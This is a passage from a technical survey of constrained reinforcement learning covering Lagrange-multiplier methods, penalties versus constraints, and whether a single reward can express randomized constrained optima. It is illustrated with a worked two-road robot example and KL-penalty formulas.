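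The method treats the multipliers as part of the state. The agent trains on many combinations of states and multipliers to learn a policy π(a|s,λ) that is good for each. Training does not adjust the multipliers in response to the constraints. Once in use, the agent acts for T₀ steps and compares the rewards it collected with the requirements. It then raises the multipliers for the requirements it missed, lowers the others, and continues with the new values, repeating these updates for as long as it runs.

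Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B bounds how far a single reward can be from its requirement. They assume that some policy meets every requirement by a margin and that the rewards collected in each period are an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. The theorem applies to the sequence of actions generated while the multipliers keep updating, so the designer cannot stop the updates at any point and keep the current policy.

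They ran the monitoring example for 1,000 periods of ten steps. The probability of staying in R₁ kept jumping between 0 and 1. Neither policy meets the requirements by itself, but the share of time in R₁ averaged one third. An ordinary primal-dual method also met the requirements on average over 400,000 periods, but it reacted slowly because it had to relearn its policy every time the multipliers changed. In the stretch they show, the multiplier for R₁ passed the critical value at about period 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about period 390,000. The constraint violation builds up during such delays.

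In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps, usually by a wide margin. The requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and the task had no other reward to maximize, so the test shows that the method can satisfy constraints but not that it can find a near-optimal policy.

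The multiplier λ records past shortfalls, so the method is a form of steering. In the two-road example, the robot takes the fast road while λ is at most 30. A failed trip raises λ by 0.9η, and a successful one lowers it by 0.1η. If λ starts at 30 and never reaches zero, the robot follows the rule from the section on schedules, taking the fast road whenever at most 10% of its trips so far have failed.

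Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start the multipliers at zero, which can allow many excess failures early on. With η = 1, the robot would take the fast road for about 300 trips before the multiplier reached 30, and would fail about 60 times where the owner allows 30. A step size of 0.1 lowers the bound on the lost reward from about 0.4 to 0.04, but raises the initial excess from about 30 failures to about 300. This excess disappears from the long-run average, but the owner still bears the losses from those failures.

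### Averages, saved policies and augmented Lagrangians

Another repair is to average the oscillating policies. In the two-road problem, they take the fast road about half the time, so their average is close to the fair coin. Averaging is easy if the policy is a table, provided that the designer averages occupancy measures and not the action probabilities in each state, but it is hard with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the average of the policies, while a designer has only their parameters, and a network with averaged parameters generally doesn't behave like the average of the networks.

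The designer can instead draw at random from all the policies produced in training, as described earlier for shared budgets. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the drawn policy may violate the constraint badly. As a result, practitioners usually deploy the last policy, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. The objection about memory is sound, but the one about violations is weaker because it applies equally to the two-road robot once its coin has come up heads. Violations matter more if the designer draws a policy once and keeps it for many runs.

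Lu and colleagues prefer the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that adds a quadratic penalty with weight β. For the two roads, as long as the constraint is active, the robot maximizes

4 + 6q − λ(0.2q − 0.1) − (β/2)(0.2q − 0.1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.5 + 5(30 − λ)/β, if this lies between 0 and 1. At a price of 30, the fair coin is now the only optimum. The price also converges to 30, because the paper's update rule adds β/2 times the excess failure probability, which halves the remaining distance each time. With β = 300 and a starting price of 0, the robot's q starts at 1, falls to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and is within 0.0005 of one half after ten updates.

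This works because the penalty depends on the square of the overall failure probability, which no fixed reward for individual steps can express. The reward the agent effectively maximizes changes with its policy, so the usual Bellman equation doesn't apply directly, as Lu and colleagues note. They needed a different argument to prove that the final policy comes within ε of the optimum in both reward and constraint. Their bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64. They also assume that a run can start in any state. On a small grid with a cliff, their method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method oscillated. On larger simulated robots, it performed about as well as established methods.

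Others have proved that the final policy converges when training is regularized, for instance with a small bonus for randomness. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* surveys this work and notes that several earlier methods relied on separate speeds and nested loops and guaranteed convergence only in the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, drop the assumption about starting states and reduce the exponent in the bound from 6 to 3.5. They tested their method on a problem much like the two roads, in which one action earns a reward of 1 and the other counts towards a requirement of 0.7. The only optimum takes these actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Their method converged, while the standard method was still oscillating after 1,000 iterations.

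### Does dual ascent find a deterministic optimum?

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, claim a stronger result. They minimize a discounted cost while requiring that an endless run stay safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε. They add a second bit to the safety bit from earlier work. The new bit equals 1 only at the first unsafe step, so its expected sum over the run is the probability of ever being unsafe. The constraint therefore becomes an ordinary limit on an expected total.

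Cordiano and colleagues use dual ascent. At round k, their algorithm finds a deterministic policy that is optimal for the current price, then adds αₖ × (risk − ε) to the price, where the risk is that policy's probability of ever being unsafe. The price can't fall below zero. The step sizes αₖ shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Cordiano and colleagues claim that the algorithm converges to an optimal, feasible deterministic policy. They acknowledge that several policies can be optimal at the final price and that some may be infeasible, and they present their proof of feasibility as a key contribution.

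The proof begins with the fact that the price converges to a finite limit. The sum of the adjustments is then finite while the sum of the step sizes is infinite, so the weighted average of risk − ε over all rounds is at most zero in the limit. This part is correct. The proof then applies the Stolz–Cesàro theorem, which implies that if the successive risks converge, their weighted average converges to the same limit. Cordiano and colleagues assume without proof that the risks converge and that their limit is the risk of the final policy. The theorem doesn't justify these assumptions, because a weighted average can converge even when the individual terms don't.

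The two-road problem shows that they can, though the calculation is not in the paper. Let the fast road cost 0 and the slow road 6, which keeps the earlier difference, and let ε = 0.1. The problem fits the paper's assumptions because a set of two actions is compact and the failure can come from a continuous disturbance that pushes the robot out of the safe area with probability 0.2 on the fast road. With step sizes αₖ = 100/k and a starting price of 0, the price first passes 30 in round 11.

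| Round | Price before | Optimal policy | Risk | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 29.29 | fast road | 0.2 | 30.20 |
| 12 | 30.20 | slow road | 0 | 29.37 |
| 13 | 29.37 | fast road | 0.2 | 30.13 |
| 14 | 30.13 | slow road | 0 | 29.42 |

As the steps shrink, the price converges to 30 and the weighted average of the risks converges to 0.1, but the risk at each step keeps switching between 0.2 and 0. Both roads are optimal for the Lagrangian at the limiting price. However, the fast road is infeasible, and the slow road has an expected cost of 6, compared with 3 for choosing between the roads with a fair coin. No deterministic policy is both optimal and feasible, so the claim is false as stated.

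It can still hold in particular problems. If only one policy is optimal at the final price, and the risk changes gradually as the price approaches that value, the risks converge and the rest of the proof works. This may be true of the paper's own test, in which a unicycle with a continuous steering angle and random disturbances has to avoid an obstacle with probability at least 0.9. Even there, the best route could switch abruptly from one side of the obstacle to the other as the price changes. Continuous disturbances can ensure, through purification, that a deterministic optimum exists, but not that dual ascent will select it from the policies that tie at the final price.

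### The case for fixed penalties and the case against them

Many designers keep the penalty fixed during training, then look at the result and try another penalty if necessary. There is a reasonable case for this, since they can use standard training software and avoid the oscillation that a changing penalty can cause. A penalty also suits a quantity that the owner wants to keep low but has no clear limit for. And if the owner would accept either of the two roads, it does no harm that a penalty can select only one of them.

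Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, grant most of this but argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They discuss deep learning in general, where the designer usually trains a single model rather than randomizing over several. One of their examples minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit below 1 on sin x. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. If a penalty of c sin x replaces the constraint, the minimum is at π/2 when c is below 1 and at 0 when c is above 1. At c = 1 both ends are optimal.

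This problem resembles the two-roads example but is worse, because π/6 isn't optimal at any price, whereas the robot's fair coin is at least one of its optimal policies at the critical price. The problem has a duality gap, which randomization would close. A fair coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 meets the limit on average and gives an average objective of 0.5, which is better than the 0.87 at π/6. But this doesn't help an owner who needs each trained model to meet the limit.

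Their experiments suggest that penalties are also hard to tune. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable price, 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. The adjustable price added about 5% to the running time of this task, much less than the time needed to retrain for every new penalty.

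Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument about accountability that doesn't depend on any experiment. Others can check and dispute a stated limit of 10% failures, and raising it to 15% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 35 to 25 can look like routine tuning, even though it may have a larger effect.

Constrained training also has difficulties, which Ramirez and colleagues list. In the cosine example, plain gradient updates don't converge. They do converge if the designer adds a term proportional to the current violation to the price, which amounts to using an augmented Lagrangian, but the designer must then also tune the strength of this damping. A constraint that holds on the training data can also fail on new data, but this is not a reason to prefer penalties, which have the same weakness.

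### A price tuned for one environment

Suppose the owner of the two-road robot sets a penalty of 35 per failure. The robot takes the slow road, which is at least feasible. The owner uses the same penalty in two other towns, where the slow road is again perfectly safe and worth 4.

| Town | Value of the fast road | Its probability of failure | Price at which the roads tie | Choice at a penalty of 35 | Best policy for a requirement of 0.90 |
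|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.20 | 30 | slow, worth 4 | fair coin, worth 7 |
| Richer customers | 14 | 0.20 | 50 | fast, infeasible | fair coin, worth 9 |
| Safer fast road | 6 | 0.08 | 25 | slow, worth 4 | always fast, worth 6 |

In the town with richer customers, the penalty no longer outweighs the gain, and the robot fails in 20% of trips. In the town with the safer road, the penalty keeps the robot off that road even though it meets the requirement. The requirement of 0.90 means the same in all three towns, but the critical penalty is the difference in value divided by the difference in failure probability, and both can change. A penalty that kept the robot safe in testing can therefore become too small when the rewards grow.

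The designer may not know which environment the agent is in. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, and the reward and the constraint are each evaluated in their own worst case. If the range shrinks to a single value, the critical multiplier is 1 and the duality gap is zero. If the probability can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the critical multiplier is about 1.32 by the paper's formula. The gap is then positive, so even the best price gives the wrong value as well as the wrong policy.

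## Why no single reward has exactly the constrained optima, 2020 to 2026

At the critical penalty of 30 per failure, the fair coin is optimal for the two-road robot, but so are the fast road and the slow road. No reward makes the fair coin the only optimal policy, for a reason that applies to every constrained problem whose solution has to randomize.

This bears on the reward hypothesis, stated by Richard Sutton in 2004, that we can usefully describe any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes two readings. The broad reading is that the field will progress fastest if researchers concentrate on problems with one objective. The narrow reading is that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Szepesvári concludes that the narrow reading is too limiting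 for problems with constraints, but still supports the broad one because algorithms for constrained problems use algorithms for unconstrained ones as components.

### Which policies a reward can make optimal

Take a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 and any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Let r(s,a) be its average over next states. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return from state s, and Q*(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The loss from choosing a is

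g(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

The loss is never negative, and in every state at least one action has a loss of zero. These are the optimal actions. For any policy π, the expected discounted sum of the losses is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ g(sₜ,aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − r(sₜ,aₜ) − γ V*(sₜ₊₁) ) ]

= E[V*(s₀)] − R(π).

The second line follows because each −γV*(sₜ₊₁) cancels the V* term of the next step, so only the first V* term remains. The right side is the policy's shortfall from the best possible return. It is zero exactly when the policy never takes an action with a positive loss. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if it takes only optimal actions in the states it visits, and it may mix those actions in any proportions.

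For any Markov reward, picking one optimal action in each state gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. If no such policy is a constrained optimum, the reward's optimal policies can't be exactly the constrained optima. In the two-road problem, any reward that makes choosing a road by a fair coin flip optimal must make both roads optimal actions at the depot. A robot that always takes the fast road is then optimal too, though it fails twice as often as the owner allows.

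The argument also applies when a fixed schedule can replace randomization. In the endless run with γ = 0.9, a robot could follow a schedule that uses the fast road for exactly half of the discounted time. This schedule is deterministic but not stationary, and any reward that made it optimal would also make it optimal to take the fast road forever.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each such set consists of all the policies that keep to a nonempty set of allowed actions in each state. A designer can make any set of this kind optimal by setting the reward to 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others. Because these are the only possible sets, no reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

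Their description is not exact for states that a policy never reaches. Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one with the highest expected return from the starting states, so a policy can choose a disallowed action in a state it never reaches and still be optimal. The description is exact for policies that are optimal from every state, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this version. The conclusion about randomization holds under both definitions because the proof above uses only the states a policy visits.

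### Rewards on whole runs

A Markov reward can't pay a bonus for a pattern, such as using each road once in two trips. But a reward G that depends on the whole run fails for a similar reason. Its expected value is

Σ Pr(run) × G(run), summed over all possible runs,

which is linear in the probabilities of the runs. For runs of fixed length, any policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, which may use the history. By linearity, if the lottery is optimal, so is every policy that it might draw.

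On a single trip, the two-road robot has no history to use. Whatever G is, each road has a fixed expected reward, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected reward halfway between the two. The coin can therefore match both roads but never do better than both. This argument doesn't apply to entropy bonuses, which reward the agent for acting unpredictably, because they depend on the policy's probabilities and not only on what happens in a run.

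An exact match can be impossible even when some constrained optimum is deterministic. Suppose the robot at the double junction earns 1 for each fast exit, and its average wear may be at most 1. Every policy with an average wear of exactly 1 is then a constrained optimum. Alternating exits is a deterministic one, and tossing a coin before the run and using the same exit twice is a randomized one. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take two fast exits in every run, which causes a wear of 2 and exceeds the limit.

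### What a reward can still do

Every constrained optimum is optimal under some reward. A constant reward is a trivial example, because it makes every policy optimal. The reward with the critical price is more selective. Suppose the two-road robot also has a third road with a success probability of 0.90 and a value of 6. At a price of 30 per failure, this road scores 6 − 3 = 3, while the original two roads score 4 each, so the reward correctly rules out the third road. Choosing between the original two with a fair coin also scores 4, so the reward cannot distinguish the coin from always taking either of those roads.

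A designer can do without an exact match if every policy that maximizes the new reward is a constrained optimum, because then it doesn't matter which one training finds. Such a Markov reward exists exactly when some deterministic stationary policy is a constrained optimum. If there is such a policy, the designer can give its actions a reward of 0 and all others −1. Any policy that maximizes this reward takes the same actions in every state it visits, so it has the same original expected reward and cost. If there is no such policy, any Markov reward still has a deterministic optimum, which either breaks a constraint or gets less of the original reward than a constrained optimum does.

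The double junction therefore has a satisfactory reward, which is higher for a fast exit on the first pass and a slow one on the second, but the single two-road trip has none. If the loss from forbidding randomization is small, as with the robot that passes 101 junctions, the designer can reward the best deterministic policy.

A practical drawback of these rewards is that the designer has to solve the constrained problem before writing them down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a related objection to defining goals as policies. An agent with such a goal only has to execute the policy or express it in another form, which leaves little use for its intelligence.

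The designer could also change the states. If the depot displays the result of a fair coin toss, a reward of 1 for taking the fast road on heads and the slow road on tails has only one optimal policy, which earns the owner 7 on average and succeeds with probability 0.90. This doesn't contradict Szepesvári, who claims that constrained problems cannot become ordinary ones with identical states and actions. The randomness now comes from the environment instead of the policy, and the designer still had to work out that the coin should be fair.

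Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies as the owner does, not just to have the same optimal policies, because training rarely finds an exact optimum in a complex environment. They prove that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several expected totals, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. One of their examples puts every feasible policy above every infeasible one, ranks the feasible policies by the main reward, and ranks the infeasible ones by how close they come to the threshold. No weighted sum reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

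In the two-road example, with a penalty of 31 per failure, a robot that takes the fast road with probability 0.4 scores higher than the fair coin, although it earns less and both are feasible. With a penalty of 29, a robot that takes the fast road with probability 0.6 scores higher than the fair coin, although it breaks the requirement. A partly trained robot would therefore receive the wrong signal either below or above probability 0.5, depending on the penalty.

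### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks even when every policy is deterministic. In their setup, a designer must choose a Markov reward that leads a learner to carry out a task. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. For each kind, they give an example that no Markov reward can express.

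Suppose Bob visits two states, each with the actions 1 and 2, and Alice accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. For the same reason, no reward can capture the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction, but a reward that makes all four optimal also lets Bob combine their actions into an optimal zigzag.

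In another of the paper's examples, two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, and Alice accepts just one of them. Every reward gives the two policies the same expected return. This is less of a problem for the reward hypothesis, because the difference never affects what Bob does or experiences.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This makes more tasks expressible. If Alice rejects only the policy that takes action 2 in both states, she can give action 1 a higher reward in each state. The rejected policy then has the lowest return, although the other three no longer tie. The looser standard doesn't help the two-road owner, who accepts only the fair coin, because the coin's return can't exceed the returns of both roads.

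Algorithms can find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm solves a linear program for the rewards. The program requires all acceptable policies to have the same return and maximizes the margin by which that return exceeds the return of every other policy that differs from one of them in a single state. If the largest possible margin is positive, the reward is suitable. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when rewards can be any numbers, but the problem is NP-hard in a version that allows only finitely many reward values.

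A single reward may also have to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know where Bob will act, much as the owner needed to know the town to set the penalty of 35.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each data point and varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Rewards could express a larger share of the sets under the looser standard, and a smaller share as the acceptable policies differed more.

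The experiment shows that the counterexamples aren't isolated, but it can't show how often real goals are inexpressible, since people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also restricted all their tasks to deterministic policies and mentioned constrained MDPs only as a direction for further work.

A second experiment tested a reward from the paper's algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs with the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. So a designed reward can work when one exists, though Alice had to specify the acceptable policies in full.

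### The axiom that the two-road preference breaks

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a reward can represent. They start with preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They build on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that preferences rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is preferred or the two are ranked equally, and transitivity, which rules out cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

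Independence requires, for example, that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms already give a reward of sorts, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. But it may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

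u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r is a Markov reward and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. They also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean. Alice's demand for different actions in two states breaks the fifth axiom, so a reward that remembers the first action can repair it.

The two-road owner's preference breaks independence. Let F be the fast road, S the slow road and M a fair coin flip between them. The owner ranks M above S because both meet the requirement and M is worth 7 instead of 4. The owner ranks S above F because F breaks the requirement. Mixing S with S in equal parts gives S, and mixing F with S in equal parts gives M. Since the owner ranks S above F, independence requires S to rank above M, but the owner ranks M above S. No expected utility can rank a mixture above both of its parts, however much of the history it takes into account.

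The same preference violates continuity. M ranks above S, and S above F, so continuity requires some mixture of M and F to be exactly as good as S. But any mixture that includes F has a success probability below 0.90 and so ranks below S. The only mixture without F is M itself, which ranks above S.

Independence is the axiom that matters for randomization. Suppose the owner replaces the strict requirement with a steep but gradual deduction of 100 points per unit of failure probability above 0.1. The fair coin is still the best policy, and missing the requirement by a little now lowers the score only slightly, so continuity holds. But the owner still prefers M to both F and S, which violates independence.

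Bowling and colleagues regard the reward hypothesis as settled, in the sense that it holds for exactly those goals that satisfy their assumptions and axioms. They acknowledge that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal, which leaves open whether the hypothesis or the owner's preference is at fault. Someone who regards independence as part of rationality will say the preference is confused. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that biological drives often work as minimum requirements. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within the limit it needs to survive has a constrained goal, and its best policy may be to forage half the time. The example shows how such a goal could arise, but it isn't evidence that animals randomize for this reason.

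*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Bowling and colleagues' link between rewards and preferences over policies is one natural choice among several. Their link ranks one policy above another if its expected total reward is eventually higher. A designer could keep the same reward signals but compare policies differently, for instance by first requiring one signal's total to reach a threshold. The signals would still describe the goal, but the agent would no longer be maximizing a single expected sum.

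### Thresholds as unstated trade-offs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the owner really cares about the money lost to failures, and that the 0.90 threshold only roughly accounts for it. At any fixed cost per failure, one of the roads is at least as good as flipping the coin, so on this view the owner should work out the cost and stop asking for randomization.

The reply is right for some owners, and a change in circumstances can show which ones. In the town with richer customers, the fast road is worth 14 instead of 10. An owner who loses 40 per failure should now switch from the slow road to the fast one, because 14 − 0.2 × 40 = 6, which is more than the slow road's 4. An owner who has promised a regulator a success rate of 0.90 must still meet that rate, so no fixed cost per failure describes this owner's goal in both towns.

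The cost may also depend on the total number of fast trips. Suppose a contract covers 100 trips and imposes a ruinous fine if the robot takes the fast road more than 50 times. The designer can include the number of fast trips so far in the state and subtract the fine in the reward. Every optimal policy then takes the fast road exactly 50 times, earns 7 per trip on average and has an average success probability of 0.90. The preference is now over outcomes of the 100 trips and satisfies independence, so the robot doesn't need to randomize. This works because the contract limits an actual count instead of a probability, so it doesn't help an owner who needs only one trip.

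### Several rewards instead of one

If one reward isn't enough, the designer can use several. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives each reward its own threshold and accepts a policy if its expected total reaches every threshold. This can express Alice's demand for different actions in two states. Action 2 gives 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and action 1 gives 0 on both. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10. Thresholds of 2 and −8 require the discounted number of times Bob takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8. This excludes always taking action 2, which gives 10, and never taking it, which gives 0.

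Miura proves that, for finite sets of good and bad policies, suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. At most one reward per bad policy is needed, because each reward can exclude one of them. If all the policies are deterministic, their occupancy measures are corners of the polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points. The condition then fails only if a good policy and a bad one have the same occupancy measure, which means that the task depends on unreachable states.

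In the two-road problem, suppose the fair coin is the only good policy and the two roads are the bad ones. The condition holds, and requiring a value of at least 7 and a success probability of at least 0.90 leaves only the fair coin. One reward with one threshold can't single out the coin. Miura shows that this would require that no average of good policies is also an average of bad ones, but the coin is an average of the two roads.

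Miura's agent only has to meet the thresholds, so the designer must already know the constrained optimum to set the threshold of 7. An ordinary constrained MDP avoids this by maximizing the value subject to the safety threshold. In either case, the designer has described the goal with two rewards, which should be unnecessary under the narrow reading of the hypothesis.

Another option is to use lexicographic rewards, which are ranked by priority so that the agent compares policies on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues derive such rewards from the usual axioms without continuity, building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. They study an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any benefit. No single reward can represent this preference, which leads an agent to first maximize the probability of safety and then maximize the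 expected reward among equally safe policies.

Lexicographic rewards still don't require a coin flip. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if the discounts are below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state, as in an ordinary MDP. The two-road robot always takes the slow road if success ranks first, and always takes the fast road if value ranks first. The coin flip would be the best policy if the success probability counted only up to 0.90, but a capped probability is not an expected total. Lexicographic rewards suit an owner who wants the greatest possible safety, however much value is lost. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such cases may be uncommon, because people can usually trade one objective against another.

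### Rewards that change during training

The impossibility theorem concerns a fixed reward. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that a sequence of changing rewards can lead an agent to a randomized optimum. It covers problems where the goal is to minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure, including constrained MDPs, imitating an expert's occupancies, and exploring an environment as evenly as possible. Despite the title, the paper's first lemma is that for some of these problems no fixed reward has the right set of optimal policies.

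Their method is a game between two algorithms. In each round, one algorithm sets a reward based on the policies so far, and the other finds a good policy for that reward. Suppose the two-road robot should take the fast road half the time, so the function to minimize is (q − 1/2)². The first algorithm can set the reward using the slope of this function at the average q so far. If the robot has taken the fast road more than half the time, the slope is positive and the next reward favours the slow road. If it has taken the fast road less than half the time, the next reward favours the fast road, and at exactly half the two roads are tied. Each round's policy can be deterministic, but the average q approaches one half.

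Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average of the occupancy measures converges to an optimum. With standard learning algorithms, the error shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Their bounds on the amount of data assume that the algorithm setting the rewards is given the policies' true occupancies, which in practice it would have to estimate. The analysis also assumes that the rewards are bounded, but the Lagrange multiplier on a hard constraint can grow without limit while a policy violates the constraint. In the two-road example, capping the multiplier somewhat above 30 would solve this.

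The guarantee covers the average, not the last policy, so the owner again has to pick a saved policy at random or average the policies' occupancies. The agent maximizes a single reward in each round, but none of those rewards expresses the owner's goal. For the two-road robot, the requirement of 0.90 appears only in the rule that sets the constraint's weight for the next round.

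## Entropy and KL penalties in constrained training, 2018 to 2026

At the critical price, every mixture of the two roads is optimal. Many training methods break this tie by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing unpredictably, or a KL penalty, which penalizes it for departing from a reference policy. With either term, a single randomized policy is best at each price. The theorem in the previous section doesn't cover these terms.

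### A formula for the best policy

Suppose the agent chooses once among several actions, and the designer has a reference policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π is from it:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ).

The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If π₀ gives n actions equal probability, the divergence is ln n minus the entropy of π, so penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

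With a price λ on cost, the agent maximizes

Σₐ π(a) (r(a) − λc(a)) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The weight β > 0 is the temperature. To find the best policy, define

π_λ(a) = π₀(a) exp( (r(a) − λc(a))/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) − λc(a) = β ln( π_λ(a)/π₀(a) ) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

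The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only if π = π_λ. So π_λ is the only best policy, and it gives some probability to every action that the reference can take. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for language models. In a problem with many steps, the formula holds in each state if the reward of an action also includes the best total, net of costs and penalties, that the agent can get afterwards.

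### The two roads at temperature 1

Let the reference policy choose each road with probability one half. The fast road's priced reward exceeds the slow road's by 6 − 0.2λ, so the probability q of taking the fast road satisfies

q/(1−q) = exp( (6 − 0.2λ)/β ).

| Price λ | Fast road, β = 1 | Success, β = 1 | Fast road, β = 0.1 | Success, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.731 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
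| 29 | 0.550 | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 31 | 0.450 | 0.910 | 0.119 | 0.976 |
| 35.5 | 0.250 | 0.950 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With the KL penalty, each required success probability has its own weight on cost. At temperature 1, the weight is about 35.5 for a probability of 0.95, 15.3 for 0.81 and 44.7 for 0.99. Without the penalty, the critical weight is 30 for all of them. A weighted sum of reward and cost, together with the KL penalty, therefore recovers the randomized policy.

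The penalty also makes the multiplier λ easier to find. The dual function is now β ln Z + 0.1λ, which at temperature 1 equals 7.12, 7 and 7.12 when λ is 25, 30 and 35. Without the penalty, it equals 7.5, 7 and 7.5 and has a kink at 30, where the policy jumps. With the penalty, it is smooth, and its slope is the allowed failure probability minus the actual one. When λ is 25, the slope is 0.1 − 0.146, which is negative, so λ has to rise.

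Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate that as the Lagrange multiplier rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under the current policy, divided by β. At a multiplier of 30, the robot's cost is 0.2 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.01, and raising the multiplier by 1 lowers the failure probability by about 0.01. The designer can again find the right multiplier by bisection.

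### How much the penalty changes the problem

The penalized policy solves a changed problem, though with only two roads this may make no difference. If the requirement binds, it fixes q by itself, so the penalized optimum is also the original one. If the penalty is strong enough, the requirement stops binding. At a temperature of 10 and a multiplier of zero, the robot takes the fast road with probability 0.646. It then exceeds a requirement of 0.85 but earns 7.87, when it could earn 8.5.

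With more actions, the penalty also gives probability to actions that the original optimum never uses. The third road from the previous section has a success probability of 0.90 and a value of 6. If we add it and the reference policy chooses evenly among all three roads, the Lagrange multiplier for the 0.90 requirement at temperature 1 is again 30. The robot takes the fast and slow roads with probability 0.42 each and the third road with probability 0.16, so it earns 6.84 on average instead of 7.

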